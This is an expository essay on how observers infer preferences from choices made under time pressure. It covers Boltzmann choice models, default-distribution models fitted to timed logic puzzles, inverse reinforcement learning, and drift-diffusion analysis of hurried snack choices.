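# Human choices under limited time and what they reveal about preferences

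## Inferring what people want from choices made in limited time

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists infer what people want from what they choose, but the inference becomes unreliable when people choose in a hurry. For example, suppose a woman who prefers tea to coffee reaches a station kiosk ten seconds before her train leaves. The kiosk sells both, but she buys coffee because it is at the front of the counter. An observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer, even with ten seconds to decide, would wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee.

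### From a choice back to a preference

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. The woman's utility for tea is higher than her utility for coffee, but the observer sees only purchases. To get from purchases to utilities he needs an observation model: an assumed probability of each choice, given the chooser's preferences. He then inverts it with Bayes' rule. In words, the credibility of a hypothesis about her preferences after the purchase is proportional to its credibility beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the purchase if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, with *c* for the choice and *U* for a hypothesis about her utilities,

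$$P(U \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'} P(c \mid U')\,P(U')}$$

The term P(c | U) is the observation model, and the observer's conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose he knows that 80% of passengers prefer tea. If he assumes that passengers buy their preferred drink 95% of the time, one purchase of coffee raises the probability that this woman prefers coffee from 20% to 83%. If he assumes that passengers in a rush do so only 60% of the time, the same purchase raises the probability to 27%, and he still thinks she probably prefers tea.

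Statisticians call an observation model misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the behaviour. More data does not necessarily fix this. If the position of the cups leads the woman to take coffee on 60 mornings out of 100, the observer will end up almost certain that she prefers coffee, whether he assumed that she takes the drink she prefers 95% of the time or 60%.

### Simon's satisfied chooser and Luce's probabilistic one

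Most observation models now in use build on two ideas from the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the textbook "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in complex choices, or that they could. He proposed instead a chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Researchers now call the general idea bounded rationality.

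Simon gave the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must answer each before he hears the next. If he accepts $16,000, an observer learns that he found the offer acceptable, but not how much more he would have liked $25,000. In this example, the buyers determine the order of the offers. Simon conceded that when the chooser decides the order in which to examine the options, there was no theory to predict that order, and so no way to predict which satisfactory option the chooser would take.

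The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the fact that the same person, facing the same options, does not always make the same choice. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) restates his 1959 rule as two conditions. The first is that each option in any pair has some chance of being chosen. The second is that the probability of choosing an option from a menu equals the probability of narrowing the menu to some smaller set that contains it, times the probability of choosing it from that smaller set. The second condition means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If passengers choose tea over coffee by 70 to 30, and the kiosk adds a juice that takes 20% of sales, tea must fall to 56% and coffee to 24%, which keeps the ratio at seven to three.

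Luce proved that both conditions hold exactly when each option *a* has a number *v(a)* such that its probability of being chosen is proportional to exp(*v(a)*). The choice probabilities determine these numbers up to a constant added to all of them. His condition on odds is strong. If the kiosk adds a second tea, identical to the first, the probability of choosing coffee falls from 30% to about 18% under this rule, even though nobody's view of coffee has changed.

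### The Boltzmann model

Most researchers who infer preferences from choices use Luce's formula in a slightly different form, with the number *v* split into two factors:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\,U(b))}$$

This is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax. The inverse temperature β (beta), a term from statistical mechanics, sets how strongly utility affects choice. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, whatever its utility. As β grows very large, the chooser takes the best option every time. In between, she makes mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose her more utility.

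One derivation of the Boltzmann formula assumes that the chooser misjudges the utility of each option by a random amount and takes whichever looks best. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. The typical size of an error is then proportional to 1/β. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep utility fixed but let the size of the errors depend on the time available, growing without limit as the time shrinks to zero and vanishing as it becomes unlimited. They also cite a 2015 derivation by Matějka and McKay, in which the chooser makes the best use she can of information that takes effort to process.

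Econometricians usually read the same formula another way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the random part stands for things the chooser knows and the analyst does not. On that reading, the woman who bought coffee made no mistake. Perhaps the morning was cold and she wanted something stronger. Because both readings use the same formula, the frequencies of her choices cannot show which is right, but an observer who wants to help her get what she wants needs to know.

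A further ambiguity remains even for someone who accepts that the randomness is error. Suppose a passenger chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility:

$$\beta\,[U(\text{tea}) - U(\text{coffee})] = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85$$

An observer who sets β at 1 infers a utility difference of 0.85. An observer who sets β at 2, which assumes the passenger chooses more carefully, infers a difference of 0.42. Both fit the record perfectly. A passenger with mild preferences who chooses carefully makes the same purchases as one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly, so choices alone determine only the product of β and utility. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, had this problem when they fitted a model of the same family to timed puzzles. Infinitely many pairs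 of β and utility fitted equally well, so they set β to 1 at an arbitrarily chosen reference duration of one second.

The observer can draw some conclusions despite this ambiguity. If the model is right and β is positive, the passenger prefers the drink she picks more often. If β is also the same across several pairs of drinks, the observer can say, for example, that she prefers tea to coffee by twice as much as she prefers coffee to juice. The observer can also compare β across time limits, but only by assuming that haste doesn't change her utilities. Under that assumption, if her share of tea rises from 70% with two seconds to about 84% with ten, the log-odds have doubled, and so has β.

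Mistakes help an observer infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imagine a person who chooses among QR codes, each a grid of 441 squares, and receives one euro for every black square in the code she picks. With no time to look, she relies on what catches her eye and on prior information, so her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. With unlimited time, she counts the squares and always takes the code with the most black ones, so the observer learns her ranking but not how much better one code is than another. With a few seconds, she can sample only a handful of squares from each code. She will then confuse two codes with similar counts far more often than two with very different counts, so the observer can use her error rate to measure how far apart the options are. The accuracy of that measure depends on the observer's account of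 how her errors arise.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices come in sequences, as when a driver picks a turning at each junction, and the value of one step depends on the steps that follow. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from the actions of a person or program, called the demonstrator, in a sequential task. The reward function assigns utility to the states of the task or to the actions in it. The researcher proposes a reward function, computes how someone who pursued it would behave over the whole sequence, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the function until the two agree. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips.

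Researchers need an observation model for the second step, in which a reward becomes behaviour, and they usually assume a nearly optimal demonstrator. This demonstrator typically plans perfectly and then chooses each action by the Boltzmann formula, with the action's long-run value in place of utility. The assumption is practical. A computer can look for the one best way to pursue a reward in a known environment without further facts about the demonstrator, whereas people can plan badly in countless ways. Researchers also often want a machine to learn a skill, such as driving, so they collect demonstrations from people who already have it.

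The problem also has too many solutions, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust give a trivial one, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. This fits perfectly, but the "reward" only restates her behaviour, and predictions from it can fail as soon as the environment changes. If the researcher also makes no assumptions about the demonstrator's mistakes, even more solutions are possible. Rawat and Rust observe that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people.

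### What a time limit may do to a choice

A shortage of time can push choices off course in at least four ways, and an observer would need a different model for each.

Time pressure may add noise to choices. The woman at the kiosk judges every drink less accurately, so β falls and her purchases become more evenly spread across the drinks, though she still buys tea most often. An observer who keeps β at its unhurried value will underestimate the strength of her preferences, but can recover them by lowering β by the right amount. Psychologists often explain such noise with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, producing both a choice and a response time.

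Haste may instead pull her towards a default distribution, the probabilities with which she would choose before thinking about the case at hand. If habit favours coffee, she may buy coffee more often than tea even though she prefers tea. The plain Boltzmann model cannot produce that pattern from her true utilities at any positive β, so an observer who only allows for more noise will still infer that she prefers coffee.

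She may also stop her search early. A passenger who has looked at only three of eight drinks can at best choose the best of those three. Her errors then depend on where the drinks are placed, and a drink at the far end of the counter loses sales however much people like it. In a sequential task, stopping early means reducing planning depth, the number of steps ahead that a person considers before acting. Chess players have to limit their search even without a clock. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. In two middle-game positions, he found that a search for a clearly winning line could succeed by examining fewer than 100 continuations.

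The last possibility is that the woman uses a simpler strategy, such as taking the cheapest drink. Choices made this way can be more regular than unhurried ones. An observer who fits the Boltzmann model to them may find a high β and conclude that the woman is a careful shopper who cares about little besides price.

Stopping early or using a simple rule can be reasonable. Horvitz (1987) made this argument in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* about computer systems that advise on urgent decisions, with medicine as his main example. When delay does enough harm, a rough method that finishes quickly can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. The same reasoning applies to the woman at the kiosk. Buying the nearest drink may be the best thing she can do in ten seconds, since the alternative is to miss the train, but her choice is poor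 evidence of whether she prefers tea or coffee.

Choices recorded under a single time limit often fit more than one of these accounts. A researcher learns more by varying the limit, keeping the options the same, and checking whether choices shift towards equal shares, a habitual answer, whatever people looked at first, or whatever an easy rule would pick. Researchers can test the four accounts against one another using timed puzzles, snack choices, divisions of money, gambles, chess games, short-sighted planners and ratings of AI answers.

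## Logic puzzles with 1.25 to 5 seconds to answer

Ortega and Stocker tested whether people who run out of time fall back on a default distribution. They gave participants the same few puzzles repeatedly, with different amounts of time. Each puzzle had one right answer, which the participants were trying to find. The researchers knew that answer, so they could check whether their model inferred the right preferences, which nobody can do for a passenger choosing between tea and coffee.

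### The experiment

Each puzzle showed three circles in the middle of the screen and six patches around them. Participants set each central circle to black or white, which gave eight possible answers. Each patch specified a colour for two of the three positions, and an answer was right if it matched every patch in at least one position. For example, a patch with a black first circle and a white third circle ruled out only the two answers with a white first circle and a black third circle. Together, the six patches ruled out all but one answer. The puzzles were Boolean formulas in conjunctive normal form, lists of either-or conditions that must all hold. Ortega and Stocker chose them because finding the answer takes some calculation, and disguised them as circles so that participants needed no training in logic.

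Thirty people in the United States took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned ten dollars for a session of 50 to 130 minutes. Each person practised four puzzles in 90 ten-second trials, then completed 285 test trials in blocks of 19. Each block had 18 trials with the practised puzzles and one with a fifth puzzle they had not practised. Half of the participants saw a version with the colours reversed. One practised puzzle was more common than the others and probably made up half of the trials. That schedule would give the 1.792 bits that Ortega and Stocker report for the variety of the puzzles, whereas four equally common puzzles would give two bits.

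Test trials lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Participants did not know in advance how long a trial would last, so they could not pick a quick method for short trials and a careful one for long ones. They could change their answer until the time ran out, and a cue appeared one second before the end. Participants had to repeat any block in which they got more than six trials wrong, so they needed at least 13 right answers to pass. Guessing would produce two or three.

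### A cost for departing from the default

The model comes from *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012). It describes thinking as a change in the probabilities of a person's choices, from a default distribution to a different one. This change takes time and effort. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route.

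Ortega and Braun derive the form of this cost from three conditions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities must depend only on how probable the narrower set was, and it must be higher when that set was less probable. The total must also be the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs have to add. For instance, the cost of going from eight equally likely answers to one is three times the cost of going from eight to four.

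For a whole distribution of choices, the cost is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default. With *P(y)* for the default probability of answer *y* and *Q(y)* for its probability after thinking, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

It is zero when the person sticks to her default, and it grows as she concentrates on answers that the default makes rare. Facing puzzle *x*, she then chooses as if she had picked the *Q* that maximises expected utility minus this cost:

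$$\sum_y Q(y)\,U_x(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

Here *U*ₓ(*y*) is the utility of giving answer *y* to puzzle *x*. A high β means a small penalty on thinking, so the model represents more time as a higher β.

At the maximum, she cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. The derivative of the expression with respect to *Q(y)* must therefore be the same for every answer:

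$$U_x(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} + 1\right] = \text{constant}$$

Rearranging shows that ln(*Q(y)*/*P(y)*) equals β*U*ₓ(*y*) plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the choice rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,\exp(\beta\,U_x(y))}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,\exp(\beta\,U_x(y'))}$$

The person follows her default whatever the puzzle when β is zero, and gives the best answer every time when β is very large. If the default makes every answer equally likely, it cancels out and leaves the Boltzmann model, the special case in which a person with no time to think chooses completely at random.

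The rule describes a pattern over many choices. It cannot literally describe how a person makes a single choice, because someone who already knew the utility of every answer would give the best one. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) describes one of the procedures that would produce the same pattern. The chooser draws candidate answers from her default one at a time, accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility, and stops at the first one she accepts. She resembles Simon's satisfied chooser, except that chance plays a part in what satisfies her. With a higher β, she accepts answers less readily, so she needs more draws and more time.

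*Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) shows that the model's choices move continuously from the default to the best option as resources grow. Gottwald and Braun interpret this path as a process that the chooser can stop at any point and have the best trade-off available so far. That interpretation suits the puzzles because a trial could end at almost any moment with whatever answer the participant had selected.

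### What an observer gets wrong without the default

Suppose the woman at the station kiosk has bought coffee for years, so her default is 80% coffee and 20% tea, but her utility for tea is now 1 higher than for coffee. With β at 1, coffee has a weight of 0.8 and tea a weight of 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, so she buys tea 40.5% of the time. With β at 3, tea's weight rises to about 4.02, and she buys it 83.4% of the time. If she chose by drawing candidates from her default and accepting or rejecting each one, she would need an average of about two draws at β = 1 and about four at β = 3.

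An observer who uses the Boltzmann model attributes all of this to utility. The true log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + \beta\,[U(B) - U(A)]$$

The first term is −1.39 at every β. The observer leaves it out, so he infers the following advantages for tea even if he knows β exactly. The true advantage is 1 in every row.

| β | Share of tea | Advantage of tea that the observer infers |
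|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | −0.39 |
| 2 | 64.9% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0.72 |

At β = 1 he concludes that she prefers coffee. At higher values he gets the order right but underestimates the strength of her preference.

Knowing that she has a default does not help him much if he sees her only under one time limit. A share of 40.5% would also fit a woman who likes both drinks equally and whose default for tea is 40.5%. But if he sees her under two time limits, he can subtract the log-odds under the shorter one from those under the longer:

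$$\text{change in log-odds of B} = (\beta_{\text{long}} - \beta_{\text{short}})\,[U(B) - U(A)]$$

As long as β rises with time, the option she chooses more often when given more time is the one she prefers, even if she still chooses it less often than the other. Suppose she chooses tea 27% of the time with two seconds to decide and 40% with ten. She chooses coffee more often in both cases, but under this model she must prefer tea. The observer can infer this without knowing her default or the value of β at either time limit.

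He would need the values of β to infer how strongly she prefers tea, but he can still compare pairs of drinks without them. If tea gains twice as much on coffee as on juice, in log-odds, then its advantage over coffee is twice its advantage over juice. With three or more drinks, he has to compare pairs because shares alone can mislead him. The second-best drink's share can rise for a while as it takes sales from the worst, then fall as it loses them to the best.

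The inference depends on her default and utilities staying the same at both time limits. Suppose instead that she has two seconds at one station and ten at another near her office, where she habitually buys coffee. Her default for tea is 50% at the first and 20% at the second. If β rises from 1 to 2 with the longer time limit, she buys tea 65% of the time instead of 73%, even though she prefers it. The inference also fails if time changes what she sees. If the tea is at the far end of the counter and takes her five seconds to notice, she will buy it more often when she has more time, even if she doesn't care what she drinks. An observer cannot establish from choices alone that the default and utilities stay fixed, because he can explain any set of purchases by letting them vary freely with time.

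Builders of AI assistants face a similar difficulty when they infer a user's preferences from their actions. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the user with the same choice rule, including a default.

### Fitting the model to the puzzles

Ortega and Stocker fitted the model to each participant separately. They counted how often the participant gave each answer to each puzzle at each duration. For the default, they used the proportion of all test trials on which she gave each answer. They then estimated three values of β, one for each duration, and eight utilities for each of the five puzzles. Each β applies to all the puzzles, and a participant's utilities stay the same at every duration, so the model allows time to affect choices only through β.

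A computer program found the values by making repeated small corrections. If the participant had given an answer more often than the model predicted, the program raised that answer's utility. If her choices at some duration had higher utility on average than the model predicted, the program raised β for that duration. It stopped when it could no longer reduce the average divergence between the observed and predicted choice frequencies.

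The choices could not determine the scale or the offset of the utilities, so Ortega and Stocker set both by convention. They fixed the scale by setting β to 1 at one second, which is shorter than any test trial. The offset is undetermined because adding the same number to the utilities of all eight answers to a puzzle introduces a factor that cancels, leaving every probability unchanged. They chose the offset so that, at β = 1, a participant gives an answer more often than her default would if its utility is positive, less often if it is negative, and exactly as often if it is zero.

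The model's average error was 0.0347 bits per choice, compared with 0.0498 for a Boltzmann model without a default. This means that the probabilities the two models gave to the choices were, on a geometric average, about 2.4% and 3.4% lower than the observed frequencies. Both models fitted well, in part because both have a separate utility for every answer to every puzzle. If a participant habitually answers all black, the Boltzmann model can fit this by giving that answer a higher utility in every puzzle, so the habit appears as a preference. But it cannot account for a habit that gets stronger when time is short, because a lower β weakens the effect of all its utilities at once.

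The fitted values mostly make sense. For each practised puzzle, the right answer had the highest utility, so the method recovered what the participants were trying to achieve. The most common solution had low utility on puzzles where it was wrong. Participants' defaults leaned towards that solution slightly more than its frequency justified, and also towards an answer with all three circles the same colour. β rose by roughly the same amount when the time doubled from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds as when it doubled from 2.5 to 5, so an extra second helped less the more time a participant already had.

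The results were different for the fifth puzzle, which was the most common puzzle with its colours reversed. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed the familiar answer, but the participants did not learn to do so. Each participant's utilities for the eight answers were fairly similar, and they varied from person to person. The participants presumably wanted to solve this puzzle as much as the others but didn't know how. An observer who treated their utilities as preferences would instead conclude that they hardly cared how they answered. In this model, a low utility can mean that a person does not want an outcome or that she has not worked out which option leads to it.

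The estimate for the fifth puzzle is also weak. Each participant saw it only 15 times. To avoid frequencies of zero, Ortega and Stocker added one artificial choice to every combination of puzzle, duration and answer. For the fifth puzzle, they added 24 artificial choices to 15 real ones, which would flatten the utilities by itself.

### Objections to the experiment

The conference that accepted Ortega and Stocker's paper also published its reviews, and several of the objections are serious. According to one reviewer, the researchers said in their reply that 80% of participants had dropped out. If the 30 who finished were the remaining 20%, about 150 people had started. The reviewer worried that the procedure had selected people who suited the model.

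The rule about repeating blocks is a reason to take this worry seriously. Suppose about six trials in a block had the shortest duration and the most common puzzle made up half of them. A participant who guessed at random on those six would get about five wrong, and could make only one more mistake in the other 13 trials without having to repeat the block. A participant who always gave the most common solution would get about three wrong and could make three more mistakes. The rule therefore made it easier to finish for people who behaved as the model predicts than for people who behaved as the Boltzmann model predicts at low β. Nobody knows how many people left for this reason.

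Another reviewer objected that comparing the two models was unfair because the default adds seven numbers that the Boltzmann model does not have. The researchers apparently answered with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favours models that fit well but penalises them for each number they need. By that measure, the model with a default did better for 21 of the 30 participants. Two reviewers also asked whether a model fitted to some of the trials could predict the rest, but the paper reports no such test. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, later extended the model to economic games and report that their fitted values also worked on data they had not used. But their β represents a player's reasoning resources in general, and we can learn little from a game about the effect of an extra second or two.

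The experiment used three durations, so each person's curve relating β to time is fitted to only three points, and many smooth curves would pass close to them. Ortega and Stocker also extended the fitted curves to predict that most participants would answer perfectly with unlimited time, but the experiment did not test this.

The cue causes a further difficulty because it appeared one second before the end, which in the shortest trials was only a quarter of a second after the start. One reviewer suggested that participants might have stopped working on the puzzle when they saw it and guessed. A participant might then have solved some trials completely and given her usual, default answer in the others. Averaged over many trials, her choices would also move towards the default as time shrank, without any gradual trade-off between utility and effort. An observer could still identify the right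 answer, because it would become more likely relative to every other answer as time lengthened, but he would learn nothing about how she ranked the wrong answers, because the odds between them would be the same at every duration.

In the theory, the default is how a person would choose with no time to think. Ortega and Stocker took it from the same choices they wanted to explain, including those made with five seconds to think. Grau-Moya and Braun's work partly supports this approach, because it shows that the best default for someone who meets many different situations is the average of her final choices across them. A participant who had adapted perfectly to the puzzles would therefore have had the default that Ortega and Stocker assumed. But a participant might have arrived with habits of her own and adapted only partly, and the experiment has no separate measurement that would reveal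 this.

People's default answers are hard to measure. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, considered mixing in trials with almost no time, so that people would have to answer from their default, but noted that people given so little time may not respond.

A reviewer doubted that puzzle-solving has much to do with preference, and the doubt seems justified. The participants all wanted the correct answer and differed only in whether they could find it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known goal from imperfect choices. When people choose between drinks, there is no correct answer to compare against, so an observer can't check whether a difference in utility reflects what they want or what they had time to work out.

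### Later tests with pointing and key presses

In later experiments, researchers set the reward for each action themselves. The model then has less room to fit the data by adjusting utilities.

Schach and colleagues asked ten people to move a robotic handle to one of four overlapping targets. Participants had 300 milliseconds to start moving in some blocks and a shorter personal limit in others. On average, they started after 202 milliseconds under the longer limit and 154 under the shorter one. A hit counted as 1 and a miss as 0. With less time, the movements were less precise and carried less information about which target had appeared, 1.42 bits instead of 1.56.

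The researchers then calculated the highest hit rate possible with that much information and an equally unsteady hand. On average, participants closed more than 92% of the gap between the best hit rate possible with no information and this upper limit. When one target was more likely than the others, they hit about as often while using less information, which is what the theory predicts for people who adjust their default. However, they fell further below the upper limit, perhaps because they had not fully adjusted their default. These results show that people use limited time efficiently, but do not directly show that hurried people drift towards a habitual choice.

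*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested for that drift in 200 people recruited online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. In the paper's model, the default is how often a person presses each key overall. In one task, the same key was best for two of the images and a different key was best for the third. Participants had two seconds to respond in one block and one second in the other.

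With one second, participants pressed the common key for the third image more often, although it was not the best one. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. For the first two images, where the second-best key was not the common one, presses of the second-best key did not reliably increase. Random error alone should have raised both kinds of mistake. However, the Boltzmann learner used for comparison had the same settings for both deadlines, so it could not respond to time pressure. A fairer comparison would have given it a lower β under the shorter deadline, but it would still be difficult to explain why only one kind of mistake became more common. Many variants of the model that include a default fitted nearly equally well, so the experiment also leaves some of the model's details unresolved.

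In another task in the same study, two keys always earned the reward for two of the images. One of them was also the right key for the third image. Participants pressed that key more often than the other, even when they had the full two seconds. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that they valued its reward more, although the rewards were identical.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, registered their predictions before the experiment and used deadlines of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. They recruited 101 people and analysed data from 75, excluding those who missed the deadline on 20 or more trials. Each of six images had its own key, which earned 1 point. Pressing the key for a different image lost 0.18 points. A seventh key, the safety key, earned 0.2 points whatever the image. As predicted, participants used the safety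 key more when the deadline was shorter.

Falling back on a default is only one explanation for this result. A participant who has not had time to recognise the image would earn less than 0.02 points on average by guessing among the other six keys, so the safety key's certain 0.2 points is better. She would therefore press the safety key even if she had never pressed it before. In this task, a good default and a sensible response to uncertainty lead to the same key. An observer who knew the rewards but ignored the deadline might mistake either for a preference for safe rewards.

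Thirteen of the 75 participants did much worse than the model allows for. They averaged 0.15 points per trial or less and would have earned more by pressing the safety key every time. Liu and Gershman suspect these people had not learned accurately what each key was worth. An observer who assumed they were making the best use of limited time would misread their choices, because their main problem was probably a lack of knowledge.

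Liu and Gershman also contrast their model with others that fix the default in advance, often treating all actions as equally likely. In their model, the default adapts to the task and depends on how much thinking the person can do. Grau-Moya and Braun found the same dependence in simulations. A chooser with a low β does best with a default concentrated on a few actions that work well in most situations, while one with a high β does best with a default spread over all the actions that are best in some situation.

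If people adapt their defaults in this way, an observer who compares choices under different time limits has to consider how the limits were arranged. Liu and Gershman told participants the deadline before each block, and participants had practised with each one. A person could have settled on one default for the half-second block and another for the two-second block, in which case comparing the two would no longer cancel out the default. Ortega and Stocker mixed the durations within each block and did not announce them, so their participants could not have prepared a different default for each duration. This makes it safer to infer that the answer participants chose more often when they had more time was the one they wanted.

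## Snack choices made quickly and slowly

Ortega and Stocker decided when each puzzle ended, but in most everyday choices people decide for themselves when to stop thinking, and the time they take is further evidence of what they want. If the woman at the kiosk picks tea at once, she probably likes it much more than coffee, but if she hesitates first, she may like the two almost equally. The drift-diffusion model connects the choice to the time taken and describes how both change when a person hurries.

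### Eight students and fifty snacks

Psychologists had mostly used the model for judgements with a right answer, such as which of two patches is brighter. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) tested it on food choices in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*. Eight students at the California Institute of Technology, who had not eaten for three hours, rated 50 snacks, such as potato chips and candy bars, from −2 to 2 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the experiment. They then made 750 choices between pairs of snacks with different ratings. Each pair appeared side by side for 20 milliseconds, and the student chose by looking left or right. At the end, each student had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

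Each student did this in two sessions. In one, the researchers asked the student to answer only when sure. In the other, they asked the student to answer as quickly as possible but set no deadline.

When students took their time, they chose their higher-rated snack on 83.2% of trials and needed 574 milliseconds on average. When they hurried, they chose it on 75.7% of trials and needed 426 milliseconds. The difference in speed is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.09) because there were only eight students and they reacted differently to time pressure. Six became less accurate, one hardly changed, and one improved from 66.8% to 80.7%. In both sessions, students were more accurate and faster when the two snacks' ratings were further apart.

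"Accuracy" here means agreement with the student's own ratings. A five-point scale is coarse and people do not use it perfectly, so some apparent mistakes may be good choices between snacks the student had rated inaccurately.

### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

The simplest version of the model works as follows. The woman at the kiosk starts with no evidence for either drink, so *X*, her running total, is zero. At each moment she gets a noisy impression of which drink she would enjoy more, perhaps by recalling the taste of one or the smell of the other, and adds it to the total. Impressions in favour of tea raise *X* and impressions in favour of coffee lower it. She buys tea if *X* reaches an upper boundary at *a*, and coffee if it reaches a lower boundary at −*a*. In symbols, over a short time *dt* the total changes by

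$$dX = v\,dt + dW$$

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence for tea arrives. It is positive if she prefers tea, and larger if her preference is stronger. The noise *dW* has mean zero and variance *dt*, which fixes the scale on which *v* and *a* are measured.

Two facts about this process give all the formulas that an observer needs. The noise averages out to zero, so the average total at the moment of choice is *v* multiplied by the average time taken. That total is always either *a* or −*a*. With *z* equal to 1 when she buys tea and −1 when she buys coffee, the total is *az*, and so

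$$a\,E[z] = v\,E[T], \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{E[z]}{E[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

where *E* stands for an average over many choices and *T* for the decision time.

The other fact is that the average of exp(−2*vX*) stays constant. The drift tends to lower this quantity, and the noise raises its average by exactly the same amount, because the exponential curve rises more steeply on one side than it falls on the other. It starts at 1, so it must also average 1 at the moment of choice. If *P* is the probability that she buys tea, then

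$$P\,e^{-2av} + (1-P)\,e^{2av} = 1$$

Solving for *P* gives the choice probability. The average of *z* is 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh(*av*), the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Putting this into the first equation gives the mean time:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann model if the drift is proportional to the difference in utility, so that *v* = *k*[*U*(tea) − *U*(coffee)]. The log-odds of buying tea are then 2*ak* times that difference, and β equals 2*ak*. So β is high when the woman demands a lot of evidence before she chooses, or when her impressions are informative. If she hurries by settling for less evidence, *a* falls and β falls in proportion.

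### What an observer concludes from a lower boundary

Suppose her drift towards tea stays at 0.5. She sets the boundary at 2 on a quiet morning and at 0.8 on a rushed one.

| Boundary | Share of tea | Mean time | Log-odds of tea | Average choice ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

On rushed mornings, the log-odds of her buying tea fall from 2.0 to 0.8, although her preference for tea has not changed. An observer who sees only her purchases and keeps β fixed wrongly concludes that her preference is 60% weaker on those mornings.

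Timing her choices does not help if he makes the corresponding mistake of assuming that the boundary, *a*, is fixed. The ratio in the last column equals *v*/*a*, so he will conclude that her preference is two and a half times as strong on rushed mornings, because she decides so quickly.

The two errors go in opposite directions, and he can use one to correct the other. The log-odds equal 2*av* and the ratio equals *v*/*a*, so their product is 2*v*², which does not depend on *a*. The product is 0.5 on both quiet mornings (2.0 × 0.25) and rushed mornings (0.8 × 0.625), which gives a drift of 0.5 in both cases. Response times let him separate the drift from the boundary, whereas with choices alone he could determine only the product of β and utility.

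The model measures drift relative to noise, so a change in *v* may not reflect a change in preference. If rushing also makes each impression less reliable, *v* falls even though the passenger likes tea just as much. The observer also can't safely use drift to compare how much two passengers like tea. One may have a higher drift because she likes tea more, or because she is better at imagining how it will taste.

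### Which parts of the model changed in the snack experiment

Milosavljevic and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to each student's choices and times. The simple version has a boundary, a drift proportional to the difference in ratings, and a fixed latency for seeing the snacks and moving the eyes. It implies that right and wrong choices take equally long. The full version lets the drift, the latency and the starting point vary from trial to trial, and lets the starting point favour one side. The other two are the simple and full versions with boundaries that move towards zero during the trial. Even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the full version fitted better than the simple one. Moving boundaries improved the simple version's fit in the combined data, but not the full version's.

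All eight students had a lower boundary under time pressure. Milosavljevic and colleagues report that the average fell from 0.102 to 0.060, on a scale that sets the noise to 0.1. The eight unhurried values they list average 0.116, not 0.102, but the drop is at least 40% with either figure. The average drift per rating point barely changed, from 0.123 to 0.127. This suggests that the students wanted the better snack just as much when they hurried, but settled for less evidence about which one it was.

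When the students were hurried, their total response time fell by only 26%, but the time they spent deciding fell by around 60%. The fitted latency, the part of the response time not spent deciding, was 379 milliseconds in the unhurried session and 350 in the hurried one. Subtracting it leaves about 195 milliseconds for the decision in the unhurried session and 76 in the hurried one.

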